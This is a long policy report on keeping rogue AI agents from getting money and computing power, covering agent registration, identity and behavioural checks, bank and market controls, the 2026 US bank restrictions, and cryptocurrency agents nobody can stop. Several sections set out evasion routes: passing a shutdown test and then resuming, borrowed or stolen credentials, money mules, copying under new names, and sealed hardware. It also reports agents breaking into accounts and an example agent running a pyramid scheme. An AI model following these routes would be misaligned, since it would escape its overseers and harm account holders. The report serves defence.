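The identity check establishes who operates the agent and which legal person is ultimately responsible for it. A name or a wallet address isn't enough, since a rogue system can create either. This is the most useful check against a system with no owner, because such a system would have to lie or find a person to vouch for it.

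The capability check covers the model, its tools and the tests it has passed. It helps a bank judge how much damage an agent could do, but it is weak evidence about whether the agent is rogue. Test results can also mislead. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't carry out the checks it claimed to. Research from 2009 found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. A certificate for agents could be similarly misleading if it were easy to get and dishonest operators wanted it most.

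An agent may be able to do things it has no permission to do, so KYA checks its authority separately. Limits on that authority might include a spending cap, a list of approved suppliers and an expiry date. Gong recommends putting hard limits as close to the wallet as possible, where they still hold if the software directing the agent misbehaves. These limits reduce losses even if nobody notices a problem.

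Logs should connect each action to an instruction, a model version and the tools the agent used. The agent must not be able to edit these logs. Alibaba's engineers needed records like these to trace the cryptocurrency mining to ROME. Monitoring has to continue after approval, because an agent's owner may change its model or give it new tools.

The last check covers recourse, meaning who can pause the agent, withdraw its authority or put right what it has done. Gong would let a small payment to an approved supplier go through automatically, have a human review a payment to a new counterparty, and suspend the agent after a serious anomaly. A provider could also ask the named owner to pause the agent before anything goes wrong. If the owner can't, the agent is rogue or at least badly run. However, a rogue system that expected the test could pause when asked and resume afterwards.

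### Registration before trading

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, argued in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents casually wreaking economic havoc* (2024) that agents should have to register before trading and that anyone who deals with an agent should have to verify its registration. She said rogue AI didn't keep her up at night, and she was more concerned that a customer cheated by an agent might find nobody to sue.

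The proposal is still relevant to rogue systems because it binds their suppliers. A rogue system might ignore a duty to register, but its suppliers have premises and licences that they don't want to lose. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) compares the scheme to company registration and notes that it could serve as an "off-switch". If a government revoked an agent's registration, law-abiding counterparties would stop dealing with it. They would need to check its status often, perhaps at every transaction. The program itself would keep running wherever it had a computer.

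Companies could set up their own registries, but Hadfield argues that these can govern only their members and the parties to a transaction. An outsider harmed by an agent would need a public register. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* also draws on company registration. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) suggests registering a corporation that holds the agents' computing power and money, so that there is something to confiscate.

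Hadfield and colleagues describe a more modest design from an August 2026 workshop. A third-party registry would tie each agent to a responsible person and give it a pseudonymous identifier, like a licence plate. A counterparty could ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or ask for details such as the agent's permissions. The registry wouldn't require a new law, so it could start soon. But because the checks are optional, a rogue system could look for suppliers that skip them.

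Registration has made some progress on blockchains. ERC-8004 is a draft standard for registering agents on Ethereum, a large cryptocurrency network. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* (2026) reports that the number of agents using it grew from 337 to nearly 130,000 in the first months of 2026. However, Gong cites research that found many of the entries were placeholders rather than working agents. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard's deployment as limited.

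Governments have done less. Hadfield found no US registration regime specifically for AI, though China has regimes for algorithms and chatbots. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that infrastructure for identifying agents is increasingly important, and that the means of detecting and remedying their harmful behaviour are less mature.

### Admitting the registered or barring the rogue

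A provider could admit only registered agents, or every agent except known rogue ones. Suppose there are 10 million agents and 100 of them are rogue. Under the first rule, the owners of the other 9,999,900 must register them and keep their details up to date, and the provider turns away any legitimate agent whose registration has lapsed. But the rule works before investigators have found any rogue systems, because the provider refuses unknown agents by default.

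If providers block only the agents on a list of known rogues, honest owners don't have to do anything, but any agent not on the list gets in. Investigators have to find each of the 100 rogue agents, establish that it is rogue and describe it well enough for other providers to recognise it. If an agent copies itself under a new name, they have to start again.

In the growth condition, a registration rule can raise *k*, the cost of a new copy, because each copy needs someone who is responsible for it. A list of known rogue systems mainly raises *s*, the share of copies removed.

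In a 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues suggest that services should still admit agents without IDs, but could limit what they can do. This makes sense while few honest agents have IDs, but less so for a very large payment, where one mistake could fund many copies of a rogue system.

A rogue system can also evade a registration rule for agents by claiming to be human, unless humans have to prove that they are.

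### Proving that there is a person

Websites have long used CAPTCHAs, tests meant to be easy for people and hard for software, but AI systems can now solve many of them. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a replacement that doesn't depend on people being better at puzzles. A personhood credential lets its holder prove digitally to a website that they are a person without revealing who they are.

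An issuer, such as a government, checks that the applicant is a real person, for example by meeting them or examining a physical document. It gives each person at most one credential. When the holder joins a website, their device proves cryptographically that they have a valid credential, without showing which one. The website gives them a pseudonym that works only there. The holder can't use the credential to sign up there twice, and neither the issuer nor other websites can connect the pseudonym to anything else the holder does. The scheme relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or to break modern cryptography.

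A rogue system could still borrow or steal a credential, but it would need many of them in order to grow. If a service allows one account per person, opening separate accounts for 10,000 copies of the system would take 10,000 people's credentials, whereas a service that requires only an email address might let the copies sign up without anyone's credentials.

A personhood credential is less helpful to an investigator because it doesn't reveal whom to question. A service that bans a pseudonym can't use the credential to warn other services about the holder. Adler and colleagues designed it this way to protect privacy, but the design also protects a rogue system that has borrowed someone's credential.

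The best-known attempt to extend this idea to agents comes from World, a company associated with Sam Altman that scans people's irises to verify that they are human. In March 2026, World launched AgentKit, which lets verified people delegate their identity to AI agents (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). Unchained reports that, since a later expansion, websites can confirm that an agent acts for a verified human, and the system supports agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

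World says it has verified nearly 18 million people, The Defiant reports. That is about 0.2% of the world's population, so a website that required World's proof would turn away nearly everyone. The proof also shows only that a human authorised the agent, not that the human can still stop it.

### Judging by behaviour

A provider that can't get proof that an agent is authorised can look for suspicious behaviour, such as an account that works faster than any person could or suddenly starts sending money to strangers. This can catch a rogue system even if its credentials are valid. But rogue systems are probably very rare among agents, so even an accurate detector will flag mostly authorised ones.

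Suppose a detector screens the same 10 million agents, 100 of them rogue, and catches 99% of the rogue agents while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the honest ones. These figures are invented, and they are generous to the detector, since a rogue system would try to look normal.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Honest (rounded) | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

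The detector raises about 10,099 alarms, and only 99 of them are true. A flagged agent therefore has about a 1% chance of being rogue. For half the alarms to be true, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one honest agent in 100,000, a hundredth of the rate assumed here.

If the provider automatically froze every flagged account, it would freeze about 101 honest customers' agents for each rogue one. This could be worthwhile if a freeze lasts an hour and stops a very large theft, but it would be hard to defend if the freeze lasts a month and leaves a small business unable to pay its staff. If the provider ran the test every day and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 3% of honest agents, or nearly 300,000, within 30 days.

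So an automatic response should be brief and narrow, such as holding one unusual payment, while closing an account should require more evidence. Reviewing all 10,099 alarms by hand, at half an hour each, would take one reviewer about 630 eight-hour days, and the rogue agents could be among the last cases reviewed.

Identification can make reviewing flagged agents much more manageable. Suppose the provider contacts the registered owner of every flagged agent, 95% of the honest owners confirm the activity within a day, and nobody confirms it for the rogue agents. That leaves about 500 false alarms and the 99 rogue agents, so roughly one remaining case in six is rogue. One reviewer could get through these cases in about 37 days, and a team of ten in under four.

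Honest customers need a quick way to appeal to a human who can release the money. But a rogue system can appeal too, and may write more persuasively than an honest customer. Appeals should therefore depend on the responsible person coming forward and showing that they control the agent, not on how persuasive the explanation is. Failing to answer shouldn't count as proof that an agent is rogue, because some honest owners will be ill, travelling or bad at paperwork.

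### When the papers are in order

A rogue system with a real person's credentials can pass an identity check. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face with its users' working credentials. Chan and colleagues warn that stolen or faked IDs could lead to false accusations against people who lack the money or expertise to defend themselves, and say that an ID should probably not be the only evidence in an investigation. Permissions that expire quickly and allow only small payments would limit the damage, though less so if a willing accomplice keeps renewing them.

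*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an agent without relying on the name it gives. Investigators expose the agent to distinctive content that serves as a marker, and the company running the underlying model searches its records for that marker to find the account responsible. In tests on real agents, simple markers achieved near-perfect detection when nobody tried to evade them, and markers based on meaning rather than exact wording were robust to evasion. The method doesn't require anyone to register in advance, but it does need a company with records to search, so it wouldn't trace an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer.

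An agent can also turn rogue after registering honestly. Its registration would still show a responsible owner until somebody noticed the change and revoked it. That can take a long time. Anthropic once missed an incident in its own records for seven months. Registrations could expire every few days unless the owner renewed them, so that an agent whose owner had disappeared would lose access without anyone having to investigate.

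Deciding how many registrations to revoke is also hard. If one copy of a popular shopping agent goes rogue, revoking only that copy's registration may leave other copies with the same fault running, but revoking every copy's registration could cut off millions of customers. Records of which agent created which would help to identify the other copies whose registrations should be revoked, provided the rogue copy hadn't concealed its origins.

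The hardest agent to deal with is one that runs on an open-weight model and has no operator. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that the threat of legal liability depends on having an identifiable owner who remains accountable. Such an agent could keep running after its creator lost interest or control. They expect central control by platforms and governments to make these agents less common but not to eliminate them.

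Chan and colleagues left the problem of IDs for user-run models largely unsolved. They suggested an automatic service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites, so that people who run their own models wouldn't be locked out. But a rogue system could probably get an automatic certificate too. The certificate would show that the system was the same agent as yesterday, but not that anyone was responsible for it.

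Admitting only registered agents works better here than barring known rogue systems, but only if registration requires an accountable person, and only at providers that apply the rule. A hobbyist with an open-weight model could meet that requirement by signing for their agent, while a system with no operator would have to find an accomplice or hide behind a shell company.

### The privacy objection

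As more providers demand identification, it becomes harder to act anonymously online. Chan and colleagues warn in a 2025 paper that tying agents to identities could threaten people's safety, discourage whistleblowers and reduce the expression of new ideas. A long-lived personal agent might reveal what its owner buys, reads and worries about. Hackers could steal the database that connects agents to people, or an overreaching government could demand it.

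Supporters of identification reply that a service rarely needs to know who someone is. Hadfield and colleagues describe a design in which a shop would see only a pseudonym, and a neutral third party could hold the sensitive records and release them through a legal process if the agent caused harm. This protects people's privacy from shops, but it offers less protection where the government controls the courts, and the third party would be an attractive target for hackers.

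Personhood credentials offer much stronger privacy, because even the issuer can't trace how people use them. Adler and colleagues argue that rejecting such tools could leave people with less privacy, since institutions overwhelmed by AI-powered deception might start demanding legal identities and recording everything people do. But they also warn that credentials could exclude people who can't get one and give issuers too much power. And because the credentials can't be traced, investigators can't use them to follow a rogue system from one service to the next.

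The best way to address privacy concerns is to require identification only where a rogue system could gain a lot. People already identify themselves to open a bank account, so asking who is responsible for an agent opening one takes away little extra privacy. Requiring the same proof to read a newspaper or post on a forum would take away much more and do little to stop a rogue system from getting money or computing power.

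## Bank accounts, payments and securities markets

For decades, banks have had to identify their customers, and they can refuse payments, freeze accounts and report customers to the authorities. Governments created these powers for use against money launderers and fraudsters, but most of these powers would work unchanged on a rogue AI system. Their main weakness is that a rogue system may never need an account in its own name.

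### From opening an account to getting the money back

An American bank must collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening a personal account, and must then verify the customer's identity. If the customer is a company, the bank generally has to find out who owns or controls it. An AI system can't truthfully provide the personal details, so it has to invent a person, use a real person's details or hide behind a company.

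Creating a fake identity has become easier. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, warned in November 2024 that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, often forged identity documents. Banks can report only the forgeries they notice, so nobody knows how many got through. The AI models tested in RepliBench still struggled to pass identity checks in 2025, though newer ones may do better.

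KYC checks happen mainly when a customer opens an account, so banks also have to monitor what customers do afterwards. If a student's account suddenly receives large sums from companies abroad, for example, the bank must investigate and report any suspicion to the authorities, usually without telling the customer. In the UK, the bank can ask the National Crime Agency for consent before making a suspicious payment. The agency has seven working days to answer, and if it refuses, the money stays where it is for up to another 31 days, or longer if a court agrees. A rogue system that pays for its servers by the day might not be able to keep running that long without savings elsewhere.

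Monitoring works only if banks do it. TD Bank, one of the largest banks in the US, pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors found that it had failed to monitor 92% of its transactions by volume over six years, or about $18 trillion. Three criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and a rogue AI system wouldn't have needed much skill to do the same.

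Card payments can be refused at further points, largely under contracts between the card networks and their members. The bank that issued a card approves or declines each purchase within seconds. A shop can take cards only if a bank or payment company signs it up, and Mastercard requires that company to check a shared list of merchants that others have dropped. Cardholders can dispute a payment for months afterwards, and the money then comes back out of the merchant's account. A rogue system that ran a fraudulent shop could therefore lose its income months after earning it, if the money was still in the account.

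Card networks have also started to make rules for AI agents. Under Agent Pay, which Mastercard announced in 2025, an agent has to register before it can pay on a customer's behalf. But an agent that types an ordinary card number into a website doesn't go through this scheme.

Bank transfers are harder to reverse. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the receiving bank can return only what is still in the account. The FBI has a team that contacts banks quickly after a fraud to get the money frozen. In 2023 it acted on 3,008 cases and froze $538 million of the $758 million at stake, or 71%. But victims reported $12.5 billion in losses from online crime that year, so the team froze about 4% of the total.

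Instant payments in the euro area arrive within ten seconds, which leaves even less time to intervene. Since October 2025, banks there have had to compare the payee's name with the name on the account before the customer confirms a transfer. This check could prevent some of the email fraud in METR's main example.

### Orders on a stock exchange

A rogue system would need a broker to trade shares, because only members of an exchange can send orders to the exchange directly. Brokers have to identify their customers, much as banks do. They also have to control what their customers' software does, because automated trading went wrong long before AI agents existed.

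In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010, when some brokers were letting customers send orders to exchanges without any checks. A broker must now check every order automatically before it reaches the exchange. It must reject orders that would take the customer over a preset credit limit, or whose price or size looks like a mistake. If an AI agent tries to buy $5 million of shares through an account with a $50,000 limit, the broker must reject the order. The broker must generally have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so the customer's software can't raise the limit.

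The EU's MiFID II rules on algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, cover trading in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human involvement. This includes trading by an AI agent. Firms must cap the value of orders and the number of messages they send. They must also be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange they use, and to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order. The US rule is less explicit about requiring firms to be able to cancel all their orders.

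Knight Capital, an American broker, broke the US rule in August 2012. Its faulty software sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. The SEC fined it $12 million. Cancelling the remaining orders sooner would have reduced the loss but would not have undone the trades already made.

Both sets of rules bind the firm because it can lose its licence and pay a fine, which software normally can't. So regulators don't need to decide whether an order came from a person, a simple program or an AI agent, or whether the agent still has an owner. The broker is responsible for its controls in every case, so it has a reason to find out whose software it is connecting to the market.

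Even large errors sometimes get past these controls. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked $255 billion, but the rest reached a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

The bigger problem for resource denial is that the limits exist to stop mistakes and excessive risk, and a rogue system could earn money without exceeding them. If it traded modest sums through someone else's account, none of its orders would look unusual. It might still not profit, since most people who day-trade shares lose money.

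### A proposal from inside the Bank of England

In September 2025, a blog for Bank of England staff published a proposal to use payment systems to govern AI agents in general. Denton, in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, suggests dividing the financial system into two tiers. People would go on using their accounts as they do now, while accounts or wallets under an agent's control would have extra restrictions. (Denton works on payment operations at the Bank, but the blog carries its staff's own views and not the Bank's policy.)

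Owners would have to register any wallet that an agent controlled. Regulators could cap the number or value of the agent's payments, or restrict what it could buy. Unusual payments would trigger an alert, and the authorities would already have powers to cut agents off in high-risk situations. For example, if an agent with a limit of £500 a day for cloud computing tried to rent £50,000 worth of processors, the payment would fail and someone would investigate.

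Denton gives several reasons for controlling agents through money. Payments are easy to measure, and most of them pass through a small number of banks, card networks and messaging systems that can monitor and block them. Governments already use these firms to enforce sanctions and money-laundering law. Enforcement doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it makes unwanted activity difficult enough. Regulators could also relax the caps if agents turned out to be less dangerous than feared.

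Denton goes too far when he says that withdrawing financial access could serve as a "de facto 'kill switch'". Losing access would stop an agent from buying things, but the agent could keep running on computers it had hijacked or already paid for. He also argues that AI systems without financial access can't act at a meaningful scale in today's economy, but OpenAI reported no spending by the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

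In the post, Denton acknowledges that agents could make pseudonymous payments in cryptocurrency, but argues that they would still need ordinary money for most purposes, so regulators could watch the points where people exchange one for the other. He leaves open whether central banks, consumer regulators or a new authority should run the scheme. He also expects the distinction between human and agent activity to become less clear, and mentions a journalist whose agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking first.

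This last problem may be the proposal's most serious. A two-tier system works only if the bank knows which tier a customer belongs in, and the bank will put an agent that logs in with its owner's password in the human tier.

### Agents in customers' accounts, October 2026

A year later, American banks had this problem. Meta launched Muse, a personal AI assistant, in September 2026, and some customers gave their banking passwords to Muse or similar agents. According to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), a bank's systems can't tell an agent that logs in this way from the customer. The agent has all the customer's permissions and no limits of its own, and it leaves no separate record of what it did.

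Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told investors on 13 October that the bank would not give every outside agent access. Other firms announced restrictions within days or confirmed existing ones.

| Firm | Position on outside agents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Does not let them log in with customers' credentials | Read-only data through open-banking providers, which connect apps to bank accounts |
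| Citigroup | Does not let them log in or make transactions | Limited read-only data through certain providers |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents | Is developing connections that can read balances but not move money |
| Bank of America | Limits their access to deposits until it works out who is liable | Wants a human to approve money leaving an account |
| Wells Fargo | No outright block | Use at the customer's own risk, under terms effective from 24 November |

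On 22 October, Axios reported that large banks were detecting unauthorised activity by third-party agents inside customers' accounts. Some claims in the coverage are much better supported than others.

Customers shared their passwords, and banks blocked agents. Several banks publicly confirmed their restrictions. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said his firm was stopping major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. He called the number fairly small.

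The claim that some agents acted without instruction has weaker support. It came from Axios, which relied on people familiar with the matter. In *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Axios reporter Madison Mills told CBS News there was evidence of what "appeared to look like" agents taking unauthorised actions. One example was an agent that called a bank to complain without consulting the account holder. Reuters separately confirmed that banks were blocking agents, but not that the agents had exceeded their instructions.

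Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* says there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money. Mills also said the agents weren't going rogue or draining accounts and were largely following their users' instructions. Morgan Stanley blocked outside agents too, though it said it had not seen any rogue ones on its platforms. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, argued that most of the activity came from agents that customers had authorised, and that breaking a bank's terms of service was very different from a cyberattack.

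Sacks was probably right about most of these cases. An agent whose owner can still switch it off isn't rogue, even if it makes an unwelcome phone call. But a senior bank official told Axios, according to Mother Jones, that banks had trouble telling whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had gone rogue. Another source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block agents that use customers' passwords, though banks can't count the agents they miss. Both sources could be right, because it is easier to notice that software is using an account than to find out whom it is working for.

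The banks also had a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move a customer's idle cash to wherever it earned the most interest. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm: JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year. The security problem is real, but this commercial motive makes the restrictions poor evidence of how dangerous the banks believe agents to be.

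Some of the banks' new terms may weaken the defence against rogue systems. From January 2027, Chase will treat a customer who gives an agent access as having authorised everything it does. Wells Fargo disclaims any duty to monitor agents' activity. These terms move losses to the customer, so the banks have less reason to check whether an agent is still under the customer's control. But the terms don't remove the banks' duties under money-laundering law.

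### What supervisors have asked for

Financial supervisors have written mostly about the AI agents that banks use themselves. This work is also relevant to keeping resources from rogue AI, because a bank's own agent may already have access to accounts and payment systems. If it went rogue, it wouldn't have to pass a KYC check.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, issued an AI framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes it as the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI and doesn't mean the systems are smarter than people.) In April, the OCC and the Federal Reserve had left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on risk models.

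The OCC's framework calls for stricter controls on systems that could do more harm. As Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Examiners may ask whether a bank can suspend an agent, reverse its actions and reconstruct them from records. They may also look at the people who are supposed to supervise the agent. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) reports that a person who merely clicks "approve" doesn't count as oversight.

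Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller, has said less about outside AI agents. He told Scripps News that banks had spent months "fortifying their defenses and using AI as a defense against the AI agents," but gave no figures on how well this was working.

The Financial Stability Board (2026), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published a draft "menu" of 12 practices for financial institutions in June. The final version, published on 15 October, was stricter about AI agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, it tells firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a human for approval. The board also dropped its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Dropping that advice was sensible, because managers who think of an agent as a colleague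 may expect it to notice when an instruction has an absurd result.

The IMF has concentrated on markets. Its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* recommended that authorities and exchanges review their circuit breakers, which halt trading after sharp price moves, and their rules on collateral. These measures would contain a crash that AI trading caused or worsened, but they wouldn't identify a rogue AI trader.

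None of these documents requires a bank to do anything new. The framework creates no legal requirements, and Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) says the same of the board's draft, which set no new international standards. The binding rules are older. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) says a bank that uses AI to review money-laundering alerts can still break the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, if the AI misjudges an alert. The market access rule and MiFID II also apply whether or not the software is new.

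An unsettled US rule could change how outside AI agents reach bank accounts. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told banks to share data with third parties that customers had authorised, through dedicated connections instead of shared passwords. A court blocked enforcement, and the CFPB sent a revised proposal for White House review in August 2026. If the final rule covers agents, each could have its own permissions and record, and a bank could cut one off without locking out the customer.

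The law on losses is also unclear. Under US rules on electronic transfers, customers who give someone their card or password generally bear the losses that person causes until they tell the bank the person is no longer authorized. It is less certain how this applies to software. The Paypers reports that officials think the law may need clarifying and have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions in the meantime.

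### Accounts in someone else's name

A rogue system with a stolen password doesn't have to pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks, because the account's owner has already passed them. The bank can still notice a strange payment, and it can ask for a second proof of identity before releasing a large one. This helps only if the system can't provide that proof too. Some customers give an agent the codes for this check along with their passwords so that it can work without interrupting them.

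Money mules are another way around the checks. A mule receives stolen money in their own account and passes it on, usually for a share and sometimes without realising that it is stolen. Mules have genuine documents and often an ordinary banking history. Police in 26 countries identified 10,759 of them in a 2023 operation.

Mules cost money, though, which can matter a lot to a system with a thin profit margin. In the earlier example, a copy earned $72 a day, cost $48 a day to run and paid $240 for each new copy, so the population grew by 10% a day before removals. If mules keep 20% of the earnings, the copy receives $57.60 and growth falls to 4%. If banks also freeze a tenth of what remains, growth falls to 1.6%. But a copy that earned ten times as much could still pay for nearly two new copies a day after both losses.

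Banks need an incentive to look for mule accounts, because the fraud victim is usually another bank's customer. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into making a transfer, up to £85,000. The receiving bank pays half, which makes hosting a mule account expensive. The same approach could work against rogue AI systems without proof that an AI was involved.

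Some fraud doesn't require a bank account. For example, a system that pays for a server with a stolen card number gets computing power without receiving any money. Only the card's issuer and the cloud company can refuse the purchase, and the real cardholder may not notice it for weeks. The cloud company may then lose the payment, which gives it a reason to check its customers more carefully.

Stricter controls also make an agent less useful to people who want it to manage their money. Someone with $10,000 in a typical American current account earns about $10 a year in interest at 0.1%, and an agent that moved the money to an account paying 3.3% would earn them $330. A read-only agent could find the better account and leave the customer to approve the transfer, which would keep nearly all of this benefit. Approval is much less practical when an agent makes dozens of small payments a day. A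 low spending cap and a list of approved payees would be more convenient for those payments. A hijacked agent could then waste some of its owner's money but couldn't easily send it to a server company of its own choosing.

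## Cryptocurrency and agents that hold their own funds

A bank can freeze an account because it keeps the record of who owns what. Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies have no single record-keeper. Thousands of computers each hold a copy of the same ledger, called a blockchain, and accept a payment if it carries a valid digital signature and the sender has enough coins. They don't check who signed it or whether the signer was a person.

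Software can therefore hold money without anyone's permission. A wallet program picks a very large random number as its secret key and uses it to calculate an address, to which other people can send coins. To spend them, the program signs a payment with the key. In a self-custodied wallet nobody else has the key, so nobody else can sign. (Many people instead leave their keys with an exchange, a company that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and the exchange can refuse a withdrawal much as a bank can.)

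A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold coins of its own and pay them out automatically. For example, a contract could hold a buyer's $500 and release it to the seller when the buyer confirms delivery. Once the contract is running, even its creator usually can't change it.

### Autonomy, anonymity and automaticity

Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm*, argue that these tools make agents dangerous in three ways that a bank account doesn't, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. In their running example, someone tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, and it does so by launching a pyramid scheme as a smart contract.

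Autonomy here means that nobody can halt or reverse what the agent does with its money. The pyramid scheme could go on taking money from victims after someone had shut the agent down. The paper says at one point that accounts on a blockchain can never be frozen. This is true of bitcoin, but the companies behind the two largest stablecoins (tokens that keep a steady value, usually one dollar) can freeze their tokens, as the paper later acknowledges. In 2016 most of the Ethereum network even agreed to reverse a theft of more than $50 million, but this split the currency in two, and nobody would do it for an ordinary fraud.

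Cryptocurrency is less anonymous than it sounds, because anyone can read the ledger. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. Two months later Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that about 69% of the money was still traceable and 28% had "gone dark", though companies had frozen only about 4%. A rogue AI system's payments might lead only to an exchange account in a stolen name, but they could also lead to a company that rents out servers, which would help investigators find the machines where the system runs.

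Marino and Juels add that investigators may be unable to tell an AI's payments from a person's. This matters less for stolen money, which the police would want to freeze anyway, than for money a rogue system earns by ordinary trading, which nobody has a reason to investigate.

A smart contract pays automatically, so neither side has to trust the other. A supplier who would never give credit to an anonymous customer might sell to one if a contract already held the money. Marino and Juels worry that an agent could offer a reward for a crime, and that the reward could remain on offer after the agent had gone. However, a contract cannot observe the outside world. It can confirm that coins have arrived, but it can confirm that a courier delivered a parcel only by relying on a data source, which someone could feed false information. The danger is therefore greater when an agent buys digital goods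 that a program can check than when it hires human helpers.

They recommend testing agents before giving them wallets, capping their spending, and requiring a second signature on payments. These measures would work on an agent whose developer cooperates. Their most useful suggestion for rogue agents is that stablecoin issuers could ask for proof of human approval, such as a fingerprint on a phone, before allowing an unusual payment. They acknowledge that an agent might persuade people to approve it.

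### From a wallet to an agent nobody can stop

Juels also co-edited *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a much longer survey for IC3, a cryptocurrency research group. The survey introduces the term "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" for agents that nobody can shut down. A person might release one on purpose, or an agent that began as a normal service might escape and copy itself.

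In their survey, Allen and colleagues describe the claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous as a misconception in their field. They distinguish intelligence autonomy, the ability to act on one's own perception and learning, from execution autonomy, which is resistance to tampering and shutdown. Today's agents have considerable intelligence autonomy but not necessarily execution autonomy, because whoever runs the servers can switch them off. A wallet lets an agent pay without waiting for human approval, which ordinary payment companies can also offer, but it adds neither kind of autonomy.

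An agent's execution autonomy depends on where it runs. Some developers already put agents inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed parts of a processor designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or altering their contents. The owner can still unplug the machine, so an agent would need to run on many machines with different owners. Allen and colleagues leave open the research question of how to detect and stop an agent on infrastructure where no single party has the authority to intervene.

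The law has a similar gap. According to Allen and colleagues, US financial regulation has mostly applied where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Under FinCEN's 2013 guidance, exchanges count as money transmitters, but people who merely use virtual currency do not. When one agent pays another from its own wallet, there may be no company in between that is legally required to check anything.

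Qu and colleagues describe four levels on the way to a "self-sovereign" agent. At the first, a sponsor pays all the bills. At the second, the agent's expected income covers its costs, including fees and failed attempts, but its hosting company can still shut it down by closing one account. At the third, it makes copies of itself faster than others take them down, and at the fourth, it also rewrites its own methods as conditions change. They don't think any agent has reached the fourth level, but they consider it a near-term possibility and respond to several reasons for doubt.

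Developers may have little reason to build an agent they can't control. Qu and colleagues answer that independence from any one platform protects an agent's profits, and that some people will release agents simply as experiments. But they also expect the first such agents to share a wallet with their developer or send the developer a cut. That would help with resource denial, because police can look for a developer who collects the profits, and a developer who shares the wallet can empty it.

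They answer the objection that agents can't earn enough by saying that an agent needs to be profitable only in one narrow line of work, or only some of the time. The logic is right, but they offer little evidence that any agent has managed it. They cite a 2025 test on real freelance projects in which even a leading agent succeeded at only 2.5%. In another example, an agent wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post, with no figure for what the posts cost to produce. They also argue that a handful of these agents could do a lot of harm, as early malware did, which is a good reason to prepare for them but doesn't make them more likely.

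### Agents that have tried to pay their way

Truth Terminal is the most famous agent with money. The researcher Andy Ayrey built it on an open-weight model and gave it limited freedom to post on X. CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* explains that the money came from Goatseus Maximus, a joke token created in response to its posts. Truth Terminal promoted the token, and its own holding rose above $1 million in 2024. If the owner of the tokens could sell them for $1 million, the proceeds would run 57 copies for a year at the earlier growth example's rate of $48 per copy per day. Such a gain would be hard to repeat on purpose, though, because the buyers were speculating on a joke.

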